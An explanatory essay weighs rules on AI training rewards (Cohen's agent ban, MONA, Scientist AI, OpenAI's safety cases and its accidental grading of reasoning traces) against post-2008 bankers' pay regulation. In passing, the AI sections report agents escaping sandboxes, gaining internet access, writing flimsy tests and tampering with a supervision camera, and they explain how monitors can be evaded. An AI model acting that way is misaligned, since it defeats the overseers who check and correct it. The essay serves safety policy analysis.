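The definition is clearest for systems trained only by imitation or only by reinforcement learning, but current models combine the two. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got most of their ability from imitating human text. He would exempt systems that only imitate people. A coding agent, however, learns first from text and then from rewards that arrive after hundreds of steps. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts as a long time. If they set the threshold at one day, a developer could train an agent on 23-hour tasks and let customers run it for a month.

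Enforcement has similar gaps. *Position* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own, points out that limits on training compute miss capability gained from extra computation while a model runs. Someone could also retrain an exempt imitator towards another objective. Cohen thinks it plausible that this would release abilities the imitator had but never used, though he is unsure how easy it would be.

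The ban would also stop some useful and harmless agents. Cohen accepts this, and says some long-term planning agents could in theory be "not only benign but magnificent". But he argues that nobody yet knows how to build those reliably, and that the rules should loosen as the science improves. If tests can't show that an agent is safe, only another kind of evidence can justify lifting the ban, such as a theory of which designs produce agents that wouldn't escape if they could, and Cohen thinks researchers don't yet have even a roadmap to such a theory.

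Cohen's argument is stronger for future agents than for current ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved during a test, and anyone who read the records could see it, so testing still reveals a good deal. That could change without much warning. Cohen says the idea may need more academic scrutiny before any legislature adopts it, and in the meantime he favours more openness about companies' safety tests.

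### Rewarding one step at a time

A rule could favour designs that keep much of an agent's usefulness without a long-term objective. One of Cohen's designs, Boxed Myopic AI, puts an agent and a person in a sealed room. The agent's reward depends only on events in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how it could affect the outside world, but doing that would not increase its reward. But such an agent could not interact quickly with the rest of the economy, so it could not do most of the work that companies now sell agents to do.

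In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a less confining method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *t* gets credit for everything that follows:

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Under MONA, the action gets credit only for

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward and *a*ₜ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer looks ahead, but the later results never change the score for the earlier action.

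Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which passes 60% of the time if the tests are thorough and 95% of the time if they are flimsy. If the model is rewarded only for passing, ordinary training favours flimsy tests, because their expected reward is 0.95 rather than 0.60. Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests before the model writes the program, giving thorough tests 0.8 and flimsy tests 0.3. The model then learns to write thorough tests without anyone having to detect cheating.

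Farquhar's team ran an experiment much like this. Ordinary training produced tests that were too easy, while MONA kept them useful. In a second experiment, a model assessed loan applications and was supposed to ignore a protected characteristic, although using it raised the reward. In a third, a simulated robot in a small grid could get more reward by interfering with the camera used to supervise it. In both cases, ordinary training taught the forbidden strategy, and MONA largely prevented it. The experiments with language models had only two steps and the grid was a toy environment, so they support the principle but don't show that it works for an agent that runs for days.

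MONA keeps an agent from learning good plans whose value the overseer can't see. If an odd first move leads to success 90% of the time, but the overseer sees no point in it and scores it 0.1, the agent won't learn to make it. Some of the most valuable discoveries may seem pointless at first. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the password example, an agent that earns its reward as soon as it uses the password would learn to use it unless the overseer objected. A developer could therefore defeat the method's purpose by defining a whole day's work as one step.

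Approval also takes a lot of work. If each of the 3.1 million sandboxes in Amazon's two weeks of training had run one 300-step attempt, the overseers would have had to judge 930 million steps. Another model would have to do nearly all of the judging, and it can have flaws that the agent learns to exploit during training.

### Models that answer instead of acting

Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical alternative, called Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper that describes the coin-collecting agent. One part of the system produces theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability. Another part uses those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. Training rewards accurate probabilities, and the system has no task to complete in the world. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

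Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail. When an ordinary agent proposes an action, the system estimates the chance that it would cause serious harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. In the earlier electricity grid example, the system would estimate how likely a blackout becomes if the agent loosens a safety threshold. The grid would still need an agent to maintain it, so the guardrail reduces the danger of agents but does not replace them.

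Without an agent, people would have to carry out the experiments and write the final code themselves, which would give up most of the savings that make agents attractive. The restriction is also easy to undo, because a few lines of software could repeatedly query the system for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carry it out. A law that favoured non-agentic models would therefore have to cover the software around them. No one has yet shown that Scientist AI can match the most capable models even at answering questions.

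Cohen expects a perfect imitator of human writing to be no better at advancing any particular goal than the person it imitates, however much hidden ability the imitation requires. He considers this a reason to trust imitators, but it would also give a company that wants superhuman research a reason to use something else.

### OpenAI's conditions on training

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI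 calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The first technical conditions concern the training tasks. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people review the quality of training data. A good review might have caught the spreadsheet task that needed internet access. However, it is hard to say when a review is sufficient, because a task can look sound until a model exploits it.

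OpenAI would also adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and avoid rewarding attempts that succeed. This raises the penalty *S* in the password example, but a higher penalty helps much less when graders miss most exploits.

Another condition is that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning trace. Developers read these traces to find out whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. If a grader rewards traces that look well behaved, the traces may become misleading.

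Other safeguards deal with failures of the reward. The Indian Express lists three: tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress; repeatedly attacking the company's own sandboxes; and keeping records that nobody can alter. An urgent alert would go to a person on call. If nobody acknowledged it in time, the run would pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. Developers would also track where they had used a model's output, for instance to grade other models, so that they could undo the effects if the model proved misaligned.

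Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家 names the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes are better than a majority vote because one worried manager can stop the run. But all these managers work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff.

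Mowshowitz also thinks that doing everything on the list would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known dangers can leave out unknown ones. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, when it should have to guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems before it trains at all. Mowshowitz would tolerate some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage, and OpenAI did pay.

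### Safety cases in older industries

Safety engineers have long experience with safety cases, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing its final tests is only part of the argument for its safety. By that standard, a safety case for an agent should explain why the developer chose the agent's reward and which alternatives the developer rejected.

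OpenAI's proposal moves the argument back to training, but it covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing the process into separate cases, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another, as with the agent that learned in training to delete files. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made.

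Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests a stricter minimum. To continue safely, a developer should be able to confidently make all four claims about subversion that Apollo is now assessing at OpenAI. The first is that training did not encourage subversion.

### What OpenAI says is in force

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes some of these ideas as current practice. The company says it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them.

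OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training system. It monitors all internal uses of frontier models that involve tools. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

There is some evidence that the reviews matter. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it was honest about its own actions and stayed within its permissions. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it apparently expects different training to fix the problem.

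OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1, three days after publishing its guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

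### A rule that OpenAI broke by accident

OpenAI's ban on grading reasoning traces predates the September guidelines, and the company's record of following it is a useful test of how well such conditions work. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports that graders had seen the traces in some training runs for released models. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The company found the mistake when it scanned earlier runs with an automated system it had built to detect this kind of grading. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

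According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders that accidentally assessed the model's chain of thought scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI found no clear harm. Letting graders see the traces had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and the company's measure of how well people can monitor a model stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training as a check for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

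Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals or of something equally worrying.

The remaining doubt comes from the scale of training. Two graders that can't see the traces might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison could not exclude an effect of 1%. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens (word fragments). In that case, a 1% effect in 1.5% of the training would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI treats the true size of the run as a commercial secret. The public case would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had selected its evidence to look good.

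A regulator can easily check this condition. For every episode, software can compare what the grader received with what the model wrote in its trace. Even a manual check would have had a good chance of finding the problem, because a random sample of 200 episodes from a run with a 1.5% rate has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected episode. The inspector would need the grader's input as well as the transcript, because the transcript doesn't show what the grader received.

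Less encouragingly, OpenAI broke a clear rule that it had written for itself, had good reason to follow and could easily have checked. It discovered the violation only after releasing the models. Developers probably break vaguer conditions, such as cleaning the tasks thoroughly, more often and leave less evidence when they do. Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on this one rule, because traces can become less reliable for other reasons, including training on the output of earlier models.

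### A ban, a required feature or a safety case

A rule requiring credit for stopping would be the easiest of the three to enforce, because an inspector could check compliance in the training records. It suits current agents but would not restrain the ones Cohen worries about. If credit for stopping raised the ordinary reward in the horizon example from 0.5 to 0.6, taking control within 1,000 steps would still be worth 0.90 to an agent with the longest horizon.

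A ban would restrain highly capable agents if regulators could define and find them, and it would not depend on anyone being able to test them. Its drawbacks would be greatest now, while dangerous agents are hard to distinguish from ordinary products.

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why its chosen objective is safe. The requirement can therefore cover objectives that the legislature never thought of. If Cohen is right that nobody can test a sufficiently capable long-term planner, then no honest safety case for one could succeed, and the requirement would work as a ban without a perfect definition. But this depends on who reads the case, because managers with a product to launch may accept an argument that a regulator would reject.

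The best choice for now seems to be requiring a safety case that an outside body can reject, and setting a few fixed conditions that software can check. Two good candidates for these conditions are that graders never see reasoning traces and that, on every task, breaking permissions never earns more reward on average than stopping. The outside body would have to overcome the shortage of technical staff in government.

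### Limits on capability

Most existing company rules depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If the capability is "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. These requirements apply regardless of which training objective produced the capability, so a developer can't avoid them by renaming its reward.

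Late in 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to the Greek technology magazine Infocom, the limits would form part of shared safety standards and could rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development.

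Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. If they are right, no rule about objectives would be enough, because this could happen even when the system's objective is exactly what its developer intended.

Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, in combination with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

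perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* words before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower is better.

Perplexity suits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, but it is of little use for assessing the later stage, which depends on rewards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that figures from different developers are hard to compare. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Two agents built from the same base model could count as equally capable at the start of reinforcement learning, even if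 only one will be rewarded for stopping when a task is blocked.

A capability threshold is therefore more useful for identifying which developers need close supervision than for determining what they should change. OpenAI suggests that the criteria for crossing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which it has found gets harder as models improve. A developer whose graders scored reasoning traces would have more trouble meeting those criteria.

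## Rules on bankers' pay and how they were made

Governments have more experience regulating rewards for people than for AI models, and most of it comes from the rules on bankers' pay they wrote after the 2008 financial crisis.

### What regulators thought had gone wrong

In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of financial authorities from major economies, published *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. The paper compares two employees who bring in the same profit in a given year. One is a trader who holds no positions overnight, so any losses appear the same day. The other arranges long-term loans that earn large fees at once but might default years later. Many banks would have paid both about the same bonus. If the loans later defaulted, the second employee had already received his bonus, and the loss fell on shareholders or, after a rescue, on taxpayers.

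Bonuses rose quickly in good years and fell much less in bad ones. Banks said that staff needed a reason to work hard in bad years too, and would leave if their bonuses fell far below recent levels. But this pattern let employees gain a lot from risks that paid off and lose little from those that didn't. They also had less reason to report a colleague's reckless bets, because the losses would hardly affect their own pay.

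Many banks already paid partly in shares before the crisis, but this had not solved the problem. Most employees below the top level thought they had little influence over the share price, so they focused on increasing their cash bonuses. They usually lost unvested shares only if they left the bank, however their deals turned out.

The forum doubted that banks would change on their own. Some had started adjusting pay for risk in the mid-1990s but gave up, partly because business units disputed how the bank measured their risks. Competition for staff was another obstacle, as Sepe and Whitehead also argued. In several surveys, more than 80% of people in the industry thought pay had contributed to the crisis, but they were pessimistic about any reform that did not apply to the whole industry worldwide.

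### The international standards

The forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), published more specific standards in September 2009. They cover senior executives and other staff whose actions materially affect a bank's risk. Under the standards, banks should defer a substantial part of these people's variable pay, "such as 40 to 60 percent", and more than 60% for the most senior, for at least three years. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments.

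Some of the standards deal with ways around these figures. Banks should guarantee bonuses only to new recruits, and only for the first year. Staff have to promise not to hedge, because a banker waiting for £300,000 of shares could otherwise cancel out her exposure by betting on a fall in the share price. The forum had also called it a difficult problem when new employers replace the deferred pay that recruits lose by changing jobs. Sepe and Whitehead would forbid employers from replacing it.

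G20 leaders endorsed both the principles and the standards, according to FSB (2011). National regulators then had to turn them into rules, and the percentages were only examples.

### How each tool changes a £1 million bonus

Suppose a bank awards a senior lender £1 million. She gets £400,000 straight away and £200,000 at the end of each of the next three years. Eighteen months after the award, the loans behind her bonus start to fail and the bank's share price halves. By then she has received £600,000, has sold any shares included in it, and is still owed £400,000. What she keeps depends on the terms:

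| Terms of the bonus | What she keeps |
|---|---|
| All cash, paid at once | £1,000,000 |
| Deferral, all in cash | £1,000,000 |
| Deferral, with half of each payment in shares | £900,000 |
| The same, with malus | £600,000 |
| The same, with malus and clawback | £0 |

The table excludes tax and interest. It assumes that the share price is steady until it halves and then doesn't recover, and that the bank uses malus and clawback in full.

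Deferral alone only delays payment, but it lets the bank hold part of the bonus until the results are clearer. Payment in shares reduces the bonus automatically if the share price falls, though here by only £100,000, because half of what the bank still owes her is in cash. Malus lets the bank cancel the whole unpaid amount, which is fairly easy because the bank still has the money.

Clawback covers the £600,000 that she has already received, but the bank has to get it back from her. The Financial Stability Forum warned that this could be legally difficult in some countries, except where an employee had committed fraud or broken the bank's policies. The FSB writes that banks should claw back "unvested portions" of a bonus, but British regulators would call that malus.

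A bonus cap limits variable pay to a set multiple of fixed pay. The EU's cap was 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approved, according to Freshfields' *PRA and FCA remove bankers bonus cap*. Suppose the lender has a salary of £400,000 and a bonus of £1 million. Under a 100% cap, the bank could pay her the same total as £700,000 of salary and £700,000 of bonus. She would have less to gain from a risky loan, but £300,000 would have moved into salary, which the bank cannot defer or cancel. If the bank deferred 60% of her bonus, the deferred amount would fall from £600,000 to £420,000.

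### Who counts as a risk-taker

Britain's rules apply to material risk-takers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2025), the country's main bank supervisor, defines them as employees whose work has a material impact on the firm's risk. Chief executives, finance chiefs and chief risk officers count automatically. Banks identify the others, and the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) gives them more freedom in how they do so. Regulators expect a bank to consider the highest-earning 0.3% of its staff, but the bank no longer needs permission to exclude some of them.

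A risk-taker can be exempt from deferral and some other rules if she earns no more than £660,000 in total and no more than 33% of that is variable. Some banks wanted a looser limit on the variable share. The regulators refused because someone paid largely in bonuses might have a particularly strong incentive to be imprudent.

American regulators proposed a more mechanical definition in 2016, which bankregblog sets out. At the largest banks, a "significant risk-taker" would be someone who received at least a third of her pay as incentives and was among the best-paid 5% of eligible staff. The definition would also include anyone who could commit at least 0.5% of the bank's core capital in a year, alone or as a voting member of a committee. At a bank with $20 billion of such capital, the threshold would be $100 million. In 2024, regulators asked whether to drop the second test. Without it, the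 definition could miss a modestly paid employee who approves very large loans, unless the bank or its regulator added her individually.

### Why Section 956 still has no rule

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act gave six American agencies nine months, until April 21, 2011, to write joint rules or guidelines on incentive pay. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the National Credit Union Administration and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. They proposed a rule in 2011 and another in 2016, according to *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four of them proposed the 2016 text again in 2024.

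| | 2011 proposal | 2016 proposal, repeated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Mainly general principles | The same principles, with detailed requirements |
| Deferral for executives, assets of $50–250 billion | 50% for 3 years | 50% for 3 years |
| Deferral for executives, assets of $250 billion or more | 50% for 3 years | 60% for 4 years |

The 2016 version would also have made institutions with at least $50 billion of assets defer 40% or 50% of other significant risk-takers' incentive pay, depending on the institution's size. It would have capped an executive's award at 125% of its target and other significant risk-takers' awards at 150%. An executive with a target of $1 million could have received no more than $1.25 million, however well a gamble turned out. But the proposal did not limit the target, so a bank could have set a higher one.

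The 2011 proposal attracted more than 10,000 comments, most of them copies of two letters calling for stronger safeguards or suggesting better ways to design incentive pay. Critics said compulsory deferral would make it harder to recruit and keep important staff. They later said the 2016 deferral rules were too complicated. Some preferred the general principles in the 2010 banking guidance. The American Bankers Association opposed the 2024 version, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025). The ICBA, which represents community banks, objected to new pay standards for its members (ICBA, 2025).

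Some regulators agreed with the critics. The FDIC's vice chair argued that the 2010 guidance and other supervision had already changed pay meaningfully. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2024, "I would like to understand the problem we're solving."

An SEC commissioner offered an answer that June in a speech, *Accountability in Executive Pay*. Washington Mutual, a lender that failed in 2008, had made lending growth the main 2007 goal of its chief risk officer for home loans and had given her sales targets. The commissioner also cited a Federal Reserve finding that executives' pay at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, depended on short-term earnings and not on any measure of risk.

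GAO found that pay at Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed in 2023 resembled pay at similar banks that survived, and that all of them used some of the safeguards in the 2010 guidance, such as share awards that vested over several years. Supporters of a rule can conclude that the guidance was too weak, but opponents can reply that a rule requiring more of the same safeguards might not have saved the banks.

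The requirement to act jointly has made these disagreements much harder to overcome. In May 2024 the FDIC's board allowed its staff to publish the latest proposal only if all six agencies approved it, according to *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (Reed, 2025). The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not approve it, so it never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any one of the six could block the rule by doing nothing. The agencies also regulate very different companies, from credit unions to stockbrokers. A change of administration helped to end the 2016 attempt, and a draft written in 2019 to win broad agreement was never made public.

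On February 20, 2025, GAO recommended that each of the six agencies help finish the rule "as soon as practicable", and all of them agreed. Eleven days later, the FDIC withdrew its staff's permission to publish the 2024 proposal. It announced this decision along with the withdrawal of three other proposals (FDIC, 2025). In December 2025, the SEC told GAO that it considered the recommendation closed because it could not act alone. The housing agency said in February 2026 that it was ready to resume work once all the other agencies were ready. By March 2026, none of the six had reported a new proposal, and GAO still listed all its recommendations as open.

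Other American rules partly address the same problem. Since 2022 the SEC has required stock exchanges to make listed companies recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts the company later had to correct. This would not affect an executive whose bank reported its loans correctly and later lost money on them.

### Europe's cap and Britain's change of course

The EU introduced its bonus cap in 2014 through a directive on bank capital. Britain, then a member, had to adopt the cap even though its regulators had opposed it, according to Ashurst's *The end of the bankers' bonus cap in the UK*. After leaving the EU, Britain abolished the cap in October 2023. Kwasi Kwarteng had first proposed abolishing it during his brief time as finance minister, arguing that it made London less competitive (Burges Salmon's *Bonus cap scrapped*).

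The regulators also objected to the cap on safety grounds. The cap did not limit total pay, and the PRA found that it had pushed up salaries and allowances. A bank cannot take these back when misconduct comes to light, and has trouble cutting them in a downturn. One respondent to the regulators' consultation suggested requiring more disclosure and restricting the allowances that banks had used to raise fixed pay. That might have made the cap harder to avoid, but banks could still have raised salaries.

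Britain at first kept its rules on deferring bonuses, which were unusually strict. The highest-paid senior managers waited seven years for their full bonus and received no deferred payment until the third year. They then waited up to another year before they could sell the last of their shares. Other major financial centres typically required deferral of three to five years, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods*. British regulators proposed cutting the period to five years for senior managers but, after hearing from the industry, settled on four years for all risk-takers.

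They also changed how much of a bonus banks have to defer. Previously, the share was 60% of the whole of a large bonus. It is now 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, so the deferred part of £1 million is £264,000 + £204,000 = £468,000. For a senior manager on the longest deferral, the minimum rules changed as follows:

| £1 million bonus | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
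| Cash available at once | £200,000 | Up to £500,000 |
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Deferred payments | £120,000 a year, years 3–7 | £117,000 a year, years 1–4 |
| Still unpaid after the third year's payment | £480,000 | £117,000 |

Sam Woods, the PRA's chief executive, said the new rules would "cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures" that had contributed to the 2008 crisis. The regulators expected the rules to help British banks compete for staff. They also hoped banks would pay more in bonuses and less in salary, which would make a larger share of total pay subject to malus.

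The new minimum deferral period can end before bad decisions come to light. The PRA found that about 70% of bad outcomes from risk-taking in recent years were discovered within four years, and less than half within three. The other 30% therefore appeared after the new minimum period would have ended. The true share could be higher, because the PRA could not count problems that were still hidden.

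The regulators answer that banks should freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and that clawback remains available. A bank can also cancel unpaid bonuses from years unrelated to the problem. Even so, it has much less to cancel than before. A senior manager awarded a £1 million bonus every year would have £1.17 million unpaid just after each award under the new minimum rules, compared with £3 million under the old ones.

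Banks can apply the shorter periods to bonuses they awarded in earlier years but have not yet paid. A manager who took a risk expecting to wait seven years for her bonus may therefore wait only four.

The 2025 changes did make one rule stricter. After a bad outcome, a bank must now consider reducing the bonuses of accountable managers further up the chain, as well as the bonus of the person who took the risk. Some banks asked how serious an outcome had to be, and what to do when outside events, such as market turmoil, had contributed. The regulators declined to set a threshold and left the decision to each bank.

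## What regulation of pay and commissions changed

A bank can comply with a pay rule without becoming safer. If it moves part of a banker's bonus into salary, she may lend exactly as before. Even if she lends more carefully, total losses may not fall, because risky borrowers can go to another bank. Researchers can usually see changes in the form of pay in company reports, but behaviour is harder to observe, and losses can take years to appear.

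All of these rules assume that incentive pay causes people to take risks. The best evidence for this concerns loan officers, who decide which applicants get a loan.

### Loan officers paid by volume

In 2004 one of the largest American commercial banks paid the loan officers in its New England small-business unit a fixed salary. Competitors were paying commission, so in January 2005 the bank began a trial of commission pay for about half of its officers in the unit. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) compared the two groups in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, using more than 30,000 applications that over 130 officers handled in 2004 and 2005.

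Officers in the trial received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollar value of their loans, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they reached decisions. The bank chose these officers according to which of two old personnel computer systems held their records, which had nothing to do with performance. In 2004 they had handled similar applications and made similar loans to officers outside the trial.

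Officers on commission made about 31% more loans from the same pool of applicants, and their average loan was 15% larger. The bank had hoped that commission would encourage them to find new customers, but the number and quality of applications barely changed. The officers approved more than the applicant had asked for in 17% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for officers on salary. Within a year, 5.2% of their loans were at least 90 days behind, compared with 4.2% for those on salary. At those rates, an officer who made 100 loans on salary would see about four go bad, while the same officer on commission would make 131 and see about seven go bad.

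As a safeguard, an officer could not receive the bonus if a later review found more than 5% of her approvals unsatisfactory. But on paper the loans looked much as they had before, with similar credit scores, interest rates and internal risk ratings. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were ignoring bad signs that don't appear in the file, such as doubts raised by an interview. The bank's statistical model also stopped predicting defaults well, partly because many loans were larger than those it was designed for.

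The bank's risk managers checked default rates every month. In early 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on salary. The trial is strong evidence that paying for volume changes both behaviour and losses, at least where the losses are common and appear within a year.

### Rewarding good loans instead

The effect of pay depends on what it rewards. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran a controlled experiment in which experienced Indian loan officers assessed real loan applications, making 14,675 decisions. One scheme paid officers for every loan they approved. Another paid them modestly for approving loans that performed well. A third paid more for loans that performed well and penalised officers for defaults.

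Compared with the modest scheme, paying for volume reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. Strong rewards and penalties raised it by up to 3.5%, with only a small fall in lending. Incentive pay can therefore make people more careful, and a rule that weakened all incentive pay would also weaken the kind that has this effect.

In the experiment, deferring pay weakened both good and bad incentives. When the researchers delayed payment by three months, officers put 5% to 14% less effort into screening applications, and the quality of their loans fell slightly. The same delay also reduced the harm from paying for volume. But the experiment tested only the effect of waiting for money, not the main reason for deferring bankers' bonuses, which is to learn more about their decisions before paying them.

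Officers paid for volume also gave loans better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loans' quality. A bank that relied on these ratings could think its loans were safer than a competitor's when they were riskier, and a supervisor who asked the bank for its risk data would make the same mistake.

### Chief executives in 2008

Nobody assigns chief executives' pay at random, so its effects are harder to study. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (2011) compared banks' performance during the crisis with how they had paid their chief executives beforehand. It found some evidence that banks did worse when the chief executive's interests were closer to shareholders', and no evidence that they did better. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse.

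The chief executives didn't sell shares in anticipation of the crisis and lost enormous sums. Stulz (2012) lists James Cayne of Bear Stearns with $1.06 billion of equity and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers with $912 million. On this view, the executives would have protected their fortunes if they had known how dangerous their banks' positions were, so badly designed pay cannot explain the crisis.

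Bhagat and Bolton (2011) present the opposing hypothesis, that incentive pay led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. Bebchuk's figures for Bear Stearns and Lehman support it, because executives there had cashed out enough to stay rich even if they lost their remaining shares. The executives' losses also don't prove that they had no incentive to take the risks. In Bebchuk and Spamann's example, the holding company gains on average from a bet that wipes out its shares half the time.

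The findings of later studies also differ. *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018) cites one by Kolasinski and Yang, who found that financial institutions whose chief executives had more short-term incentives held more subprime mortgages and suffered more distress. Another, by Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú, linked share-based incentives to a higher risk of default, especially at banks with a lot of debt.

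These results are all correlations, and a bank that wanted to take risks may have chosen both a bold chief executive and a pay scheme to match. The evidence is much stronger for loan officers, although most post-crisis pay rules focus on far more senior staff.

### What the EU bonus cap changed

The EU's bonus cap changed the form of pay. Colonnello and colleagues followed executives at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. In 2013, 24 of these executives, at nine banks, had contracts that allowed bonuses above the coming cap's maximum of 200% of fixed pay. The researchers compared them with executives whose contracts already complied.

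On average, those 24 contracts had allowed bonuses of up to 430% of fixed pay. After the cap, nearly all allowed less than 200%. Banks lowered the maximum bonus and raised fixed pay, and executives' expected total pay did not change significantly.

Suppose an executive had a salary of €1 million, could earn a bonus of up to €4.3 million, and usually earned half the maximum. She could expect €3.15 million in total. To keep that total the same under a 200% cap, the bank could raise her salary to €1.575 million and cut her maximum bonus to €3.15 million. Her pay would then vary less with her performance. She would earn about €4.7 million instead of €5.3 million in her best year, and €1.575 million instead of €1 million in her worst.

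After the cap, departures rose among the affected executives, but mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks. This looks more like dismissal than the loss of talent bankers had warned about. The best-paid and most experienced executives were no more likely to leave than others.

Before the cap took effect, the economist Kevin Murphy predicted in *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* that the cap would raise fixed pay, encourage excessive risk-taking and lower the quality of investment bankers. A financial industry association had sponsored an earlier version of the paper. Murphy was right about fixed pay. His prediction about investment bankers remains unresolved, because Colonnello and colleagues studied only board-level executives.

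The evidence on risk is much weaker. The December 2020 version of the study gives these results for the affected banks, relative to the others:

| Measure | Change after the cap |
|---|---|
| Cost of insuring the bank's debt against default, compared with its government's | Rose |
| Expected fall in the bank's shares in a market crash | Rose |
| Bank's share of the financial system's capital shortfall in a crash | Rose |
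| Sensitivity of the bank's shares to the market | Rose |
| Bank's contribution to distress in the financial system | No significant change |
| Volatility of the bank's shares | No significant change |

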